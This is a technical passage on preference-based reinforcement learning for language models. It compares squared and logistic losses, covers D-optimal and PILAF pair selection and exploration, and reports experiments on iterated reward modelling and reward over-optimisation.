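*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses how the loss's curvature affects the policy. If the curvature is at least c, an excess loss of e limits the mean squared error in the implied reward difference to 2e/c. The squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere, while the logistic loss has a curvature of 0.25 at a difference of 0 but only 0.0066 at a difference of 5. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore allows a root-mean-square error of up to 0.1 under the squared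 loss, and up to 1.7 under the logistic loss if c is 0.0066. The paper then uses a coverage assumption to extend this error bound to a benchmark policy, and bounds the KL divergence between the benchmark and the learned policy.

The experiment trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared its summaries with those of the initial policy. Both losses brought similar improvement at first. Performance under the logistic loss peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while performance under the squared loss stayed close to its peak. At the end of training, the log probability ratio of preferred responses exceeded that of rejected ones by about 73 under the logistic loss and 4.7 under the squared loss. The measured curvatures were 0.00066 and 2.0 respectively. Under the logistic loss, the probabilities of both preferred and rejected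 responses fell sharply, and those of rejected responses fell faster.

Stopping at 2,000 steps would have kept most of the improvement, so the collapse might have been avoidable without changing the loss. Rafailov and colleagues also found that performance on the same kind of task could rise and then fall under IPO. The experiment trained policies directly, so it doesn't show that a separate reward model should use squared loss.

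The squared loss also needs a correct model, because the benchmark policy has to minimise the expected loss on every pair separately. In that model, the preference probability is a linear function of the reward difference, which Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge is less realistic than Bradley–Terry. Suppose Bradley–Terry holds and three responses have rewards of 4, 2 and 0. Minimising the squared loss on each pair separately would give a difference of 0.76 for each neighbouring pair and 0.96 for the outer pair. The two smaller differences add up to 1.52, not 0.96, so no set of scores fits all three pairs, and the result depends on how often people compare each pair.

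The choice of loss matters less for some purposes. If each response has its own free score and pairs are drawn uniformly at random, the squared loss gives scores that are a linear function of the Borda count. These scores rank responses in the same order as the cross-entropy scores, so best-of-N selection makes the same choices under either loss given unlimited data, although the KL-penalised optimum changes.

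### Choosing pairs by their information

All of these methods work with a fixed set of comparisons. None can find a good response that the data contain no information about, so at some point the developer has to collect more judgements. The Fisher information shows which new judgements would be most useful.

Let I_n be the total information in the comparisons so far. The volume of the confidence ellipsoid is proportional to 1/√det(I_n), and a D-optimal design chooses pairs that make the determinant as large as possible. Adding a comparison with feature difference z multiplies the determinant by

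1 + p(1 − p) zᵀ I_n⁻¹ z

so the best next pair has an uncertain outcome and an imprecisely estimated reward difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest a simpler rule for active learning, which leaves out p(1 − p) and looks for the pair whose feature difference the earlier comparisons cover worst. They point to existing results on linear bandits, which allow later pairs to depend on earlier labels.

In the example of the decisive pair with n = 10,000, another comparison of a₁ with a₂ would raise the determinant by 0.01%, while another comparison of a₂ with a₃ would double it. A design that chose the comparisons that raise the determinant most would keep comparing a₂ with a₃ until the weight that separates them was estimated about as precisely as the other weight. These comparisons would restore the uniform error bound that plain maximum likelihood needs, so the greedy policy would be safe without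 any deduction.

The design depends heavily on the model being correct. If the model assumes the reward is a straight line through a known starting point, the D-optimal design eventually uses a single length difference. The fitted line can match people's choices at that difference exactly, even if the true reward is curved, so we could never detect the curve from this data.

### Sampling aimed at the policy's value

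D-optimality treats every direction of the parameter as equally important, but a policy may need only some of them. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, choose pairs according to their effect on the true reward minus the KL penalty. They work with DPO, and r here is the reward that the current policy π implies. Some pairs consist of two ordinary responses from π. In the others, the two responses come from different policies:

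π⁺ ∝ π · exp(r) and π⁻ ∝ π · exp(−r)

The first exaggerates what training has changed so far and the second partly reverses it, so their responses differ more in implied reward.

The theoretical version mixes the two kinds of pair and weights the prompts so that each pair counts in proportion to π(y₁)π(y₂)/[p(1 − p)], where p is the implied preference probability. Dividing by p(1 − p) increases the weight of a pair with an implied difference of 3 by a factor of 5.5 relative to a pair with no difference. It also cancels the same factor in the Fisher information, which leaves the covariance of the reward's gradient under the policy. This covariance is also the curvature of the penalised true reward around its maximum, up to a factor of 1/τ.

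The estimate is therefore most precise in the directions where an error would harm the policy most. Feng and colleagues prove that the shortfall in penalised reward is of order d/n for large n. The result assumes that the true reward belongs to the fitted family, and the cancellation is exact only if the current policy is optimal. They also show that each gradient descent step on the loss is approximately a gradient ascent step on the penalised true reward. The approximation is good when the implied reward differences are close to the true ones and worsens as the gap grows.

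In practice, half of the pairs are ordinary and half come from π⁺ and π⁻, which the program approximates token by token. Generating a pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation as usual, but labelling costs the same. Feng and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with τ = 0.1, and a published reward model supplied labels according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The table shows the second round of training, which started from the same policy in every case.

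| How pairs were chosen | Gold reward | KL divergence | Gold reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of 8, by implied reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference policy | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the final rewards of the other methods with about 40% less training. When the policy collected new labels at every step, PILAF again did best, at −6.42 against −7.11 for ordinary sampling. The tables have no error bars, and the labels were drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula, so they satisfy an assumption that human labels may not.

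### Responses the policy never produces

Collecting new comparisons from the current policy can leave a good response undiscovered. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) proves this with an example of two responses, whose rewards are 1 and ½. The reference policy gives the better one a probability of exp(−c/τ), where c is a constant. Online DPO starts from the reference policy and compares its own samples, so at first it almost always compares the worse response with itself. Such a comparison has the same loss under every policy, so training on it can leave the policy where it started.

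With c = ¼ and τ = 0.02, the better response has a probability of about one in 270,000 and appears in one pair in 134,000, yet the KL-penalised optimum gives it a probability of almost 100%. PILAF has the same problem at the start of training, because π⁺, π⁻ and π are identical when π = π_ref. A method that explores has to try responses because they might be good, which is the opposite of pessimism. A developer may therefore need to be optimistic when collecting comparisons and cautious when choosing the final policy.

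### Repeated rounds of labelling and optimisation

A simple way to follow the policy is to alternate between optimising it and fitting a new reward model to people's comparisons of its latest responses. Wolf and colleagues tested four such rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters and a gold model of seven billion. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions, and they repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

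In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences if each round restarted from the initial policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the distributions of the proxy and gold scores also moved apart at high divergences, even where their averages were close.

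Fitting each new reward model to all the comparisons collected so far worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Part of this advantage may come from having more data, since the pooled set was four times as large in round four as in round one. But using only the newest comparisons also prevented the collapse, with no more data than in round one. Comparing the current policy's responses therefore helps even without more data.

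The results also depended on which policy each round started from. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, because the policy's responses had become less varied and left little room for further learning. Starting from a mixture of the previous policy's initial and final parameters gave steady improvement, but the runs that had over-optimised most didn't recover, even with a better reward model.

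Pooling makes sense if the model is correct, because older comparisons still add information. If the model is wrong, the pooled fit converges to a compromise between all the policies, including abandoned ones, and a fit to the newest comparisons would eventually suit the current policy better. Pooling did better with 1,000 instructions per round, which suggests that sampling error mattered more than this bias, but that could change with more data. In either case, the next round of optimisation again searches for responses that the corrected model overrates.
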